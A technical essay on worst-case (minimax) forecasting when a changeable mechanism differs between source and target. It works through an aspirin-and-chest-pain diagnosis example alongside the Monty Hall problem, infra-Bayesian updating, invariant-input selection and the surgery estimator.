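Under 0-1 loss, q describes a randomised decision rather than a belief. At the worst-case α of 2/3, D is equally likely to match A or differ from it when Z = 1. Someone who knew this policy would be indifferent between the two answers, because every mixture of them has an expected loss of 1/3. However, always naming the label that differs from A has an expected loss of 1/2 if α = 1, and always naming the label that equals A has a loss of 1 if α = 0. Only the mixture with q = 2/3 guarantees an expected loss of at most 1/3 for every α, and no rule without randomisation can guarantee less than 1/2.

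Grünwald and Dawid give a simpler example of this problem, in which the adversary may choose any distribution over two outcomes. The worst case is an even chance of each. Every decision is a best reply to it, but only a fair coin toss is robust, so knowing the worst-case distribution doesn't help find the robust decision. The prices still help, because a robust rule has to keep the expected loss for each label at or below that label's price. In the aspirin game both prices are 1/3, and only q = 2/3 keeps both expected losses within them.

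### Why the loss function changes the answer

Patients whose A equals D have no loss half the time, so to balance the average losses, their loss when Z = 1 has to be twice that of patients whose A differs from D. The forecast that gives this ratio depends on the loss function. The two losses are 0.686 and 0.343 under Brier loss, 0.962 and 0.481 under log loss, and 2/3 and 1/3 under 0-1 loss. If Z were always 1, the two losses would have to be equal, and the answer would be q = 1/2 under all three loss functions.

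The best forecast here depends on the loss function, because the loss function also determines which distribution is the worst case. When the distribution is known, the true probability is the best forecast under every strictly proper loss. In this example, using the forecast designed for the other loss raises the worst-case loss by about 11%. The Brier forecast has a worst-case log loss of 0.535 instead of the minimum 0.481, and the log-loss forecast has a worst-case Brier loss of 0.382 instead of the minimum 0.343.

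Unequal losses can change the decision much more. Suppose that missing a cancer has a loss of 4 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The robust rule is to diagnose cancer in every patient with Z = 1, whether or not they take aspirin. This guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.5, whereas the randomised rule with q = 2/3 has an expected loss of 0.833. The robust rule takes this form whenever the loss for a missed cancer is more than twice the loss for a false alarm. Van Ommen therefore advises choosing an appropriate loss function before deciding.

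Van Ommen and colleagues show that multiplying the loss by a positive constant, or adding a fixed amount for each outcome, does not change the optimal strategies in the quizmaster game. The fixed amounts make no difference because the adversary cannot change how often each outcome occurs. Log loss therefore suits a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests all winnings. The odds on offer only add a constant for each outcome, so the same forecast gives the fastest guaranteed growth at any odds.

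### The Monty Hall problem

Van Ommen adapted the theorem from work with Koolen, Feenstra and Grünwald on the quizmaster game, which generalises the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks the middle door. The quizmaster, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two and reveals a goat. The contestant must then decide how likely the car is to be behind each closed door.

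The car's location is the label, and the quizmaster's message, the pair of doors still closed, corresponds to A. The mechanism that may change is how the quizmaster chooses which door to open when the car is behind the middle door, the only case in which there is a choice. Nothing corresponds directly to chest pain, but the rule that the quizmaster may not lie fits the same scheme. If Z reveals the car whenever the message is false, a lie leaves the contestant with no loss, so the adversary has no reason to lie.

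If the quizmaster opens the right-hand door whenever possible, then seeing it opened leaves the car equally likely to be behind the left and middle doors, but if the quizmaster opens it only when forced to, the car is certainly behind the left door. The probability for the middle door can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Under Brier and log loss, the robust forecast is 1/3 for the middle door and 2/3 for the left, the same as if the quizmaster tossed a fair coin whenever there was a choice of doors to open. Under 0-1 loss, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) gives the familiar advice always to switch doors.

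Many people answer one half, because they treat the message as only eliminating one door. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* studies when such naive conditioning is correct. It requires "coarsening at random", which means that the probability of sending a message must be the same for every outcome the message allows. The paper shows that this condition holds infrequently. In the Monty Hall problem it is impossible. A car on the left forces the quizmaster to open the right-hand door, and a car on the right forces the quizmaster to open the left-hand door. The condition would therefore require the quizmaster to open both doors with certainty when the car is in the middle.

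For log loss, van Ommen and colleagues found a mirror image of this criterion, which they call reverse coarsening at random. In the worst case, an outcome must have the same probability after every message the quizmaster uses that allows it. For a message the quizmaster never uses, the shared probabilities of the outcomes it allows must add up to at most 1. The middle door has a probability of 1/3 after either message, so the fair coin meets this condition.

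In another example, someone rolls a fair die and announces either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. After the first announcement, naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. The robust forecast gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2, but 1/6 each to 3 and 4, because a roll of 3 or 4 could have led to either announcement.

The condition is this simple because log loss depends only on the probability given to the true outcome, so equal losses mean equal probabilities. In the aspirin game, the expected log loss is also averaged over Z. Equal losses then mean that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true outcome, weighted by how often each value of Z occurs, is the same for every value of A in use. This is the equation √(1 − q) = q from the log-loss solution.

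Brier loss also depends on how the forecast divides probability among the wrong outcomes. Van Ommen and colleagues show this by splitting one of the Monty Hall doors in two. The four doors have prior probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The quizmaster's first possible message leaves doors 1 and 2 closed, and the second leaves doors 2, 3 and 4 closed. Under log loss, the robust probability for door 2 is 1/3 after either message. With the same forecasts, the Brier loss when the car is behind door 2 would be 0.889 after the first message and 0.667 after the second, so an adversary would send the first more often. Under Brier loss, the robust probability for door 2 is 0.378 after the first message and 0.282 after the second.

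They also prove exactly when the worst-case distribution does not depend on the loss function, for losses that treat all outcomes alike. This happens when every message leaves exactly two outcomes, or when the messages have an exchange property. The property holds if, whenever you remove an outcome from one message that a second message lacks, you can replace it with an outcome found only in the second and get another permitted message. The Monty Hall problem meets both conditions. For any other family of messages, some prior probabilities make Brier and log loss give different worst-case distributions, unless the family splits into separate games or has one message inside another. The loss function matters in the aspirin game, even though it has only two labels, because chest pain is random evidence and not just a list of the outcomes that remain possible.

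### Solving larger problems

Exact solutions soon become complicated. The probabilities in the running example are all simple fractions, but the worst-case distributions under Brier and log loss contain √2 and √5. With other inputs, the equations can be polynomials of high degree or not polynomials at all. *Computing Minimax Decisions with Incomplete Observations* (Van Ommen, 2017) describes a second difficulty in the quizmaster game. An exact method requires knowing which messages the worst-case quizmaster uses, and the number of possible sets of messages grows exponentially. The paper gives a fast method based on linear programming for some families of messages and suggests general convex optimisation for the rest.

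A numerical solution avoids both problems. The proof of the 2019 theorem already puts the task in a suitable form, which is to maximise the concave function F over the weights μ(d, a), with one linear constraint for each label. The running example has four weights and two constraints. If A stood for ten binary inputs with changeable mechanisms, it would have 1,024 possible values, and a problem with two labels would have 2,048 weights. Under 0-1 loss with randomisation, the problem is a linear programme. Without randomisation, van Ommen and colleagues show that finding the contestant's best rule is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

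Existing software can do much of this work. *Disciplined Saddle Programming* (2023) reports that disciplined convex programming, a set of rules for writing problems so that they are certain to be convex, is available in MATLAB, Python, R and Julia. It develops a similar approach for saddle problems, which lets a modeller state the minimax problem directly.

The rule is worth checking as well as the distribution. Any rule's worst-case loss is easy to calculate by finding the highest expected loss across values of A for each label, then averaging these losses using P(d). The rule is no further from optimal than the gap between this loss and the entropy of the solver's distribution.

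The check matters because a nearly optimal distribution can give a noticeably worse rule. If a solver stops at α = 0.6 in the running example, the entropy is 0.3429, only 0.0003 below the maximum. But the best reply to this policy, q = 0.571, has a worst-case loss of 0.367, which is 0.024 above the minimum. Entropy is flat near its peak, so a small error in α hardly changes it, but the forecast changes in proportion to the error.

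When the table of weights is too large to store, a modeller can alternate between finding the worst case and improving the predictor. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) uses this approach for a related problem where the unknown is a prior distribution. Each round uses simulated data to find the worst prior for the current estimator, then adjusts the estimator slightly to reduce its loss under that prior. The convergence result is weaker than for a concave maximisation. With high probability, the procedure ends close to a local minimum of the worst-case loss, which may not be the global minimum.

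## In what sense is the method Bayesian, and when should the worst case be taken?

The robust forecast uses Bayes' rule to combine the prevalence of the disease with the evidence, but it treats the prescribing policy differently from ordinary Bayesian statistics. An ordinary Bayesian describes ignorance of the policy with a prior, a single probability distribution over the possible values of α0 and α1, and chooses the forecast with the lowest average loss under that prior. A robust Bayesian uses a set of priors and chooses the forecast with the smallest worst-case average loss across the set.

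The size of the set of priors reflects how much the modeller is willing to assume. As Lim and Park (2026) describe in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, a robust Bayesian with only one prior in the set is an ordinary Bayesian, while one with every possible prior in the set follows the minimax rule of classical statistics, which needs no prior. Van Ommen's game lies between these extremes because it uses a single distribution for the disease, learned from source data, but allows every possible distribution for the policy.

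A modeller who knows more about the policy can shrink the set. If they knew that α in the target was between 0.7 and 0.95, the worst policy would be α = 0.7. The robust q would fall from 0.586 to 0.462, and the guaranteed Brier loss from 0.343 to 0.323.

### One prior on the policy

For a single patient, only the mean of the prior affects the forecast. The probabilities of the possible targets are linear in α0 and α1, so averaging them over a prior gives the same table as replacing α0 and α1 with their prior means. A uniform prior has a mean of 1/2, so q, the forecast probability that D differs from A when Z = 1, is 2/3.

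Pain is evidence about the policy, because it is more common under policies where A often differs from D. It would therefore be a mistake to work out the conditional probability for each policy and then average the results, which gives 0.614.

| Prior on the policy | Mean α | q | Expected Brier loss if the prior is right | Worst-case Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the source policy continues | 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.164 | 1.339 |
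| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| Any prior with this mean | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

The spread of the prior starts to matter with the second patient. Someone certain that α = 1/2 and someone who thinks α is equally likely to be 0 or 1 make the same first forecast. After one confirmed diagnosis, the latter knows the policy exactly, while the former has learned nothing. (Target patients' inputs can also reveal the policy, even without diagnoses.)

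### A prior that nobody holds

As the last row of the table shows, the robust rule is the Bayes rule for a prior with a mean of 0.586. Statisticians call such a prior least favourable, because no other prior gives the best forecaster a higher expected loss. It is not unique, since it could put all its weight on α = 0.586, or 58.6% on α = 1 and the rest on α = 0.

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, point out that for any convex set of distributions, the minimax rule is equivalent to conditioning one particular member on the observation. That member, the least favourable prior, depends on the loss function (under log loss the mean would be 0.553), but a hospital's prescribing policy can't depend on how forecasts are scored. The prior is therefore a by-product of the calculation and need not be anyone's opinion.

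The argument for using the worst-case prior anyway is that the guarantee doesn't depend on believing it. The expected loss is 0.343 under every policy, so the forecaster doesn't have to defend a view about prescribing. An ordinary Bayesian has to defend one, and the table shows how much can depend on it. The robust rule also gives up little in this example, since someone with a uniform prior would expect it to lose only 0.010 more than their own rule. Grünwald and Halpern add that minimax is less pessimistic than its reputation suggests, because it is linked to maximum entropy, which few people consider pessimistic.

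The argument against taking the worst case is that the prior it implies can look absurd once the data have been seen. Lim and Park give an example, adapted from earlier work by Jörg Stoye, in which a fair coin assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment. The minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest possible expected shortfall from what someone who knew both success rates would achieve. Here, it adds the successes on the new treatment to the failures on the old one and adopts the new treatment if the total is more than half the sample. Suppose that the old treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients (55%) and the new one in 99 of 100. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, which is less than half of 1,100, so the rule keeps the old treatment.

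Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by one particular amount, here about 2.3 percentage points. The difference estimated from the data is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2, so nobody who had seen the data would choose a treatment on the basis of such a prior.

The example is extreme, because a fair coin would practically never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 patients. They found that the rule sometimes rejects a treatment that a conventional significance test would accept, and that it does so often enough to matter, particularly when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

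Another example in the same paper is closer to the hospital problem. A policymaker has estimates of a policy's effect from two study populations, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the target differs from the effect in one population by at most 1 and from the effect in the other by at most 2. The minimax regret rule uses only the estimate from the closer population and adopts the policy if that estimate is not negative. If the estimates are −0.05 from the closer population and 5 from the other, the rule rejects the policy. Yet subtracting 2 from the larger estimate for the difference between populations, and another 1.96 for sampling error, still leaves a positive effect of 1.04.

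This objection is weaker for a single diagnosis. If α = 0.586, about 35% of patients take aspirin and have pain, so meeting one such patient does not discredit the worst-case policy. A run of confirmed diagnoses could discredit it. If A matched D in 95 of the first 100 patients, it would be hard to justify forecasting for the next one as though α were still 0.586.

### Taking the worst case after seeing the patient

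So far the forecaster has chosen the whole rule before meeting any patient. It may seem more natural to wait, update every possible target on the patient's inputs, and then guard against the worst of the updated distributions. For a patient who takes aspirin and has pain, the probability of cancer under a given policy is

α1 / (α1 + 2(1 − α0))

The probability of cancer in a patient who takes aspirin is 0 if none of the sick take it and 1 if none of the healthy do, and other policies give every value in between. Before seeing the inputs, the forecaster knew that the probability of cancer was exactly one half, but now it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening dilation.

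Peter Walley illustrates dilation with a fair coin tossed twice, an example that Grünwald and Halpern retell. The second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss is known, the probability that the second lands heads is one half. Afterwards, it could be anything from 0 to 1, because the two tosses might always match or always differ. Dilation reasonably describes what the observer knows, but it combines badly with worst-case decisions.

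For the full interval, the cautious forecast is 1/2, with an expected Brier loss of 0.5 for that patient. The same forecast applies to patients who have pain but don't take aspirin. Under the policy α = 0, every patient has pain, so the guarantee for the whole rule worsens from 0.343 to 0.5, which is no better than forecasting 1/2 for everyone.

When the disease is rarer, conditioning before taking the worst case is worse than ignoring the patient's symptoms. At a prevalence of 20%, forecasting 20% for every patient has a Brier loss of 0.32 under any policy, and the robust rule chosen in advance guarantees a loss of at most 0.267. Conditioning first still gives a forecast of 1/2 for every patient with pain, so it only guarantees a loss of at most 0.5.

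The forecaster's preferences are also inconsistent over time. Under the same criterion, the best choice is q = 0.586 before the forecaster meets the patient and q = 1/2 afterwards. The forecaster could have predicted this change from the start.

### Two games with different timing

Grünwald and Halpern attribute the conflict to when the adversary chooses. In van Ommen's game, the adversary picks a policy before anyone knows the patient's inputs, so the right strategy is the plan made in advance. In the alternative game, both players see the inputs before the adversary picks a distribution from the set, so the right strategy is to take the worst case after conditioning. Each strategy remains right throughout its own game, and the apparent inconsistency comes from switching games partway through.

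The early choice fits the hospital problem because a prescribing policy is in place before the patient arrives, and the same policy covers patients with every combination of inputs. The late choice would fit if someone fixed the inputs, say aspirin and pain, and then decided which hospital to take such a patient from. Unless the problem involves a selection like this, the worst case should be taken before conditioning.

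For some sets, the timing makes no difference. Grünwald and Halpern prove that conditioning on the input before taking the worst case is also optimal before the input is seen if the set is rectangular, a condition whose general form Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that takes its input frequencies from one member and its label probabilities given each input from other members.

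The running example is not rectangular. Under α = 0, every patient has pain. Under α = 2/3, a patient with pain is equally likely to have D equal to A or different from it. Combining the two gives a population where everyone has pain and half of the patients have D equal to A. But the modeller takes P(Z | A, D) as invariant, and it implies that half of the patients with D equal to A have no pain, so no prescribing policy could produce this population. A forecaster who conditions first still guards against it, which is why the guarantee rises to 0.5.

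*Partially Identified Ambiguity* shows how the extra distributions can distort a decision. A policymaker must approve or reject a policy whose effect in the target is either between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The two ranges are equally likely, and the policymaker is confident that the average effect is zero. A study identifies the correct range with probability p. Evaluated before the study, approving the policy whatever the result has a worst-case expected loss of 0. If the policymaker conditions on the result before taking the worst case, the expected worst-case loss from the same decision is 2p − 1, which grows as the study becomes more accurate. Conditioning first allows beliefs under which the average effect is not zero.

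The paper recommends conditioning first only when the set of priors leaves undetermined just what the data can never determine, and no restriction links one range to the other. Its proof also assumes that every prior in the set predicts the same distribution of data. The aspirin problem doesn't meet this assumption, because the proportion of patients with pain can be anything from 50% to 100%.

Grünwald and Halpern also give a condition under which the best plan is to ignore the observation. For every label distribution that the set allows, the set must contain a member with that label distribution in which the observation and the label are independent. If the records contained aspirin use but not pain, the condition would hold, since a hospital might give aspirin to everyone. The robust forecast would then be the prevalence. With pain in the records, the condition fails because a patient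 without pain always has D equal to A.

The best plan may differ from both conditioning first and ignoring the observation. In a variant of the Monty Hall problem with a small cost ε for switching doors, the best plan is always to switch. A contestant who ignored the quizmaster's message would keep the original door to avoid the cost, and one who conditioned first would switch with probability 1/(2 + ε). The aspirin forecast of 0.586 also differs from what either approach would give.

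A criterion due to Walley avoids this conflict. It counts one rule as at least as good as another only if the first rule's expected loss is no higher under any member of the set, and conditioning is then always right. But this leaves many rules unranked. For patients with pain, q = 0.5 is better than 0.586 when α = 1 and worse when α = 0, so neither ranks above the other.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

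Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, also uses the worst case over a set, but its updating rule keeps the earlier plan optimal. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

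Each member of an infra-Bayesian set is a weighted probability distribution together with a number called the offset. After an observation, the update keeps the part of the distribution that fits the observation and adds the expected reward from everything ruled out to the offset. The agent then takes the worst case, across the set, of the remaining expected reward plus the offset.

The aspirin example shows why this works, with losses in place of rewards. Suppose the plan is q = 0.586 and the patient turns out to take aspirin and have pain. Under a given policy, the remaining probabilities are (1 − α0)/2 that the patient is healthy and α1/4 that the patient has cancer. The offset is the plan's expected loss on all other kinds of patient, which comes to 0.172(1 + α0 − α1). If the forecaster now gives probability x to the patient being healthy, the total is

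(1 − α0)(1 − x)² + α1x²/2 + 0.172(1 + α0 − α1)

At x = 0.586, the total is 0.343 for every policy. Any other x has a higher total under some policy. For example, x = 1/2 gives 0.422 when α0 and α1 are both 0. The forecaster therefore has no reason to change the plan. (The full update also rescales the whole set, but it treats every policy alike, so the choice stays the same.)

Ordinary conditioning discards the offset. It also rescales each policy's remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which removes the information about how unlikely the observation was under that policy. These two omissions together give x = 1/2, whereas leaving out only the offset would give x = 2/3.

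The drawback of consistency is that the forecast for this patient depends on losses for patients who never came. A forecaster who thinks only the patient in the room should count will find this odd. The update also preserves the original plan whether it is good or bad, so it does not answer Lim and Park's objection. They propose choosing a worst case separately for each possible observation, then averaging the results using one distribution over the observations. This is consistent by design, but in the aspirin example an accurate distribution of A and Z would already determine the policy.

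Aryal and colleagues confirmed that their infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its set has a single member. They then tested it on a choice between two arms, which pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. Both agents had an ordinary prior about which arm was better. The Bayesian agent also had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent allowed for both kinds of world without assigning them probabilities. The table gives the results for agents that always took the action that looked best at the time. Regret is the difference between the reward from the best policy, chosen with knowledge of the true world, and the agent's reward.

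| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but when almost all worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The experiment compares a set with a single prior. It doesn't show how much the offset contributes, because none of the agents took the worst case after ordinary conditioning. The program also handles only small problems in which actions don't change the state of the world.

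### Learning how environments vary

A modeller with data from several hospitals can estimate how much their policies differ instead of making no assumption about it. A hierarchical model treats each hospital's policy as a draw from a common distribution, which is estimated from the hospitals already seen. If their values of α averaged 0.8, the forecast for a patient at a new hospital would be close to q = 1/3. This forecast is sensible if the new hospital resembles the others, but its expected Brier loss is 0.889 if the new hospital has reversed the policy (α = 0).

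*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents a hierarchical model for numerical outcomes when a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome. The input means vary between environments and come from a common prior. Two sets of coefficients are the same in every environment: β, the effect of the inputs on the outcome, and K, which captures the association that the hidden cause creates. The model estimates β and K from labelled data in the training environments and uses unlabelled inputs from the target environment to adjust its predictions there.

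In a simulation with one input, the model was trained on 500 cases, and the input was then shifted by 3 in the target. The model's 95% prediction intervals contained 96% of the unseen outcomes, while ordinary regression predicted poorly. To separate β from K, the model needs training environments whose average inputs differ enough. If it includes an intercept, it also needs at least one more environment than there are inputs. When the environments are too similar, the answer depends increasingly on the prior.

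The model gives a full predictive distribution and avoids the pessimism of a worst case, but it assumes that K stays the same. In the original aspirin example, where smoking is the hidden cause, K would change if a hospital changed how readily it gave aspirin to smokers. The model therefore doesn't cover the shift that van Ommen's game concerns.

### Modelling an opponent's aims

When a real opponent controls the changeable mechanism, a Bayesian can try to predict what the opponent will do. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed this approach, called adversarial risk analysis, in 2009. The analyst puts probability distributions on the opponent's goals and beliefs, then works out the opponent's best action for many random draws from them to get a probability for each action. The analyst then minimises expected loss under these probabilities.

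Suppose A is a feature that a fraudster can manipulate. The analyst thinks there is a 70% chance of an attack, which would lower α to 0.1, and a 30% chance that α stays at 0.9. The mean of α is then 0.34, which gives q = 0.795. If the analyst is right about the fraudster, the expected Brier loss is 0.270, compared with 0.343 for the robust rule. If the analyst is wrong, the expected loss from predicting q = 0.795 could be as high as 0.632. This approach is of little use for a prescribing policy, because a hospital has no hostile aims to model.

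## Is it safest to use only the relations that stay the same?

A simpler option, which needs neither a prior nor an adversary, is to predict only from relations that stay the same between source and target. Some methods use only inputs whose relation to the label is invariant. The surgery estimator keeps all the inputs but removes the changeable mechanism from the model. Both approaches avoid the source predictor's worst errors, but in the running example neither matches the robust rule's guaranteed Brier loss of 0.343.

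### Choosing invariant inputs

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) look for a set of inputs S for which P(D | S) is the same in every setting, and predict from those inputs alone. With data from several sources, a modeller can test which sets have been invariant so far, but not whether the relation will also hold in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the relation will hold there, and they doubt that anyone can say anything useful about an unseen target without a similar assumption.

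Ignoring informative inputs can reduce the average error as well as the worst-case error. In one model, the label depends on some inputs in the same way in every setting. One further input is the label multiplied by a coefficient, plus noise, and the coefficient varies between settings. If the coefficient averages zero, a regression that leaves out this input has a lower expected error in a new setting than one that uses all the inputs. If the average is not zero, the same is true once the coefficient varies enough.

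*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three blood measurements in mice. The first measurement affects the second, and the second affects the third. A drug directly changes the first and the third, and the task is to predict the second in treated mice. In untreated mice the third is the better predictor, but the drug changes its relation to the second, so relying on it could cause extreme errors. The first is a noisier predictor, but the drug does not change its relation to the second. The paper's method uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to rule out unsafe sets of inputs, without requiring the modeller to know the causal graph. It assumes that the change of setting does not directly affect the label.

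### Why no input qualifies in the aspirin case

A modeller who knows the causal graph can find the safe sets of inputs by d-separation, a set of rules for reading independence from the graph. The node C marks whether a patient comes from the source or the target. A set of inputs is safe if C gives no further information about D once the modeller knows those inputs.

Information can pass along a path between two nodes in either direction, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing a variable on the path normally closes it. But where two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is already closed, and knowing that variable or one of its effects opens it.

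Two paths connect C with D in the aspirin graph:

- C → A ← D
- C → A → Z ← D

With no inputs, both paths are closed, because arrows meet at A in the upper path and at Z in the lower one. Knowing A opens the upper path, since a prescription is stronger evidence of cancer at a hospital that gives aspirin mainly to smokers. Knowing Z opens both paths, because pain is an effect of aspirin. Knowing both A and Z still leaves the upper path open, so the only safe option is to use no inputs.

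The share of patients with pain who have cancer depends on aspirin use. It is a third if everyone takes aspirin and two thirds if nobody does.

The only stable predictor of this type therefore assigns every patient the prevalence, 50%, and has a Brier loss of 0.5 under every policy. As van Ommen points out, this means making the same decision for every patient.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that predicting from an invariant set is minimax optimal for squared error. For any possible target distribution, they construct a second one in which the label and the invariant inputs keep the same joint distribution, but the other inputs are noise. In the second distribution, no predictor can do better than the best one that uses only the invariant inputs, and that predictor has the same loss in both distributions.

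This is consistent with the lower figure of 0.343 because the theorem covers a larger set of targets than Γ. It allows every distribution with the same P(D | S). When S is empty, that includes every distribution in which half of patients have cancer, even those in which aspirin and pain have no connection with it. But the modeller also knows P(Z | A, D), and no prescribing policy can make both inputs useless. Guarding against targets that the modeller has already ruled out raises the figure from 0.343 to 0.5.

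*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes a related result for linear models, in which the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over a wide class of changes. In the aspirin graph, neither input causes the label D, so a predictor that uses only the label's causes again outputs the prevalence.

One practical argument for the empty set is that any better rule relies on an estimate of P(Z | A, D). Van Ommen notes that such a rule may lose its advantage if this distribution is hard to learn from the data.

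### How the surgery estimator works

The surgery estimator recovers some of the lost information by working with the factors of the joint distribution. In the aspirin case it has three steps:

1. Write the joint distribution as P(D) · P(A | D) · P(Z | A, D).
2. Delete the changeable factor, P(A | D). For a patient with aspirin use a, this leaves P(D) · P(Z | a, D), the distribution that D and Z would have if someone outside the system had set aspirin use to a. The usual notation is P(D, Z | do(a)).
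3. Divide by the total over the values of D to get a forecast:

P(D | do(a), z) = P(D) · P(z | a, D) / Σ P(d) · P(z | a, d)

with the sum running over d. In the graph, step 2 cuts every arrow that points to A, which gives the method its name. In the odds formula for the diagnosis, it sets the ratio that depends on the prescribing policy to 1.

For an aspirin-taker with pain, the product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for cancer and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for no cancer. The forecast probability of cancer is therefore 1/3, so q, the probability that D differs from A, is 2/3. The calculation does not use the source policy, so a modeller would get the same forecast from any hospital's records.

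Hidden causes can prevent step 2. An interventional distribution is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it uniquely. In the original aspirin case, smoking is hidden, but the interventional distribution is still identifiable. P(D) is the frequency of cancer in the records, and P(Z | A, D) can also be computed directly from the records because no hidden variable affects both aspirin and pain.

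Suppose instead that an unrecorded inflammation causes chest pain and also leads people to take aspirin. Aspirin-takers in the records will then have more pain than aspirin alone would explain. The size of this excess depends on the prescribing policy, and no amount of source data can separate the inflammation's effect from the drug's.

Subbaswamy and colleagues handle such cases with the existing ID algorithm. Given a graph, it either expresses the interventional distribution in terms of quantities the modeller can estimate or returns a failure if no such expression exists. Their own algorithm tries every subset of the remaining inputs, keeps the identifiable forecasts, and returns the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data. The number of subsets doubles with each extra input.

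They prove that this search finds a stable surgery estimator whenever one exists, and that every predictor based on an invariant set of inputs can be written as a surgery estimator. Surgery therefore works wherever input selection does. It also works in some cases where input selection fails, such as the aspirin case.

### The forecast is invariant but its loss is not

For patients with Z = 1, the surgery forecast is 2/3 at every hospital. Its expected Brier loss is 4/9 for patients whose A equals D and 2/9 for the others, so it depends on how often the hospital's policy makes A equal D:

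| Rule | Loss if α = 0 | Loss if α = 0.5 | Loss if α = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Surgery (q = 0.667) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Robust (q = 0.586) | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

A predictor can thus be invariant while its loss doubles from one hospital to another. Even when the model leaves out the policy, the policy still determines how many patients of each kind the predictor is used on.

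The surgery forecast also does not give the true frequency of disease at every hospital, because among patients with Z = 1, D differs from A in two thirds of cases only if α = 1/2. But if the set of inputs S is invariant, P(D | S) is the true frequency in every target, though it may be uninformative.

Like surgery, the robust rule uses only P(D) and P(Z | A, D) and gives the same forecast whichever hospital supplied the data, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than invariance. The robust rule has the lower worst-case loss, but surgery has the lower loss at any hospital with α below 0.544 and is the best rule for someone with a uniform prior on the policy.

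Under log loss, surgery's worst-case loss is 0.549, and the robust rule's is 0.481. Under 0-1 loss, surgery predicts the more probable label, which for patients with Z = 1 is always the one that differs from A. Its expected loss is at most 1/2. No deterministic rule can guarantee a lower loss, but a randomised rule can guarantee 1/3.

### Which entropy should be as large as possible?

Section 4.2 of the first version of the surgery paper (2018) argued that surgery gives the robust Bayes prediction. The argument starts from the link between the worst case and maximum entropy. Members of Γ differ only in the changeable mechanism, P(A | D), so the worst case is the member in which that mechanism has the most entropy. This happens when every value of A is equally likely, whether or not the patient has cancer. Under such a policy, the true P(D | A, Z) equals the surgery forecast.

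The mistake is in the choice of entropy. Maximising the entropy of P(A | D) finds the policy that makes aspirin use hardest to guess from the disease. The predictor has the opposite task, which is to forecast the disease from aspirin use and pain, so the adversary should maximise the expected entropy of D given A and Z. Maximising the joint entropy of all three variables would not repair the argument, because that includes the unpredictability of pain:

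| What the adversary maximises | α | q | Worst-case Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of A given D | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Joint Shannon entropy of D, A and Z | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expected Brier entropy of D given A and Z | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.343 |

The error is easy to miss because the expected Brier entropy of D at α = 0.5 is 0.333, only 0.010 below its maximum. The guaranteed losses differ by ten times that amount.

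The published 2019 version no longer equates the two solutions. It acknowledges discussions with van Ommen about Section 4.2, and it replaces the general claim with two conditions under which surgery is minimax optimal for squared error. One is that the surgery forecast equals an ordinary conditional probability P(D | W) for some set of inputs W. The other is that the forecast does not depend on the changeable variable.

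### Replacing the mechanism instead of removing it

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) show that predictors like surgery are not minimax optimal in general. They sort stable predictors into three levels by how precisely they can remove the unstable parts of a graph. Suppose that both cancer and unrecorded smoking affect who gets aspirin, but only the effect of cancer varies between hospitals.

| Level | Operation | Result in this case |
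|---|---|---|
| 1 | Condition on a subset of the inputs | Loses the information in both aspirin and pain |
| 2 | Intervene on a variable, as surgery does | Keeps pain, but cuts the stable influence of smoking on aspirin as well as the unstable influence of cancer |
| 3 | Compute a counterfactual | Can cut only the influence of cancer, or replace it with another |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. The more precise predictors are harder to learn. Source data are always enough to learn a level 1 predictor, but hidden causes can make a level 2 predictor impossible to identify. Level 3 generally also requires assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, and no experiment can settle some counterfactual claims.

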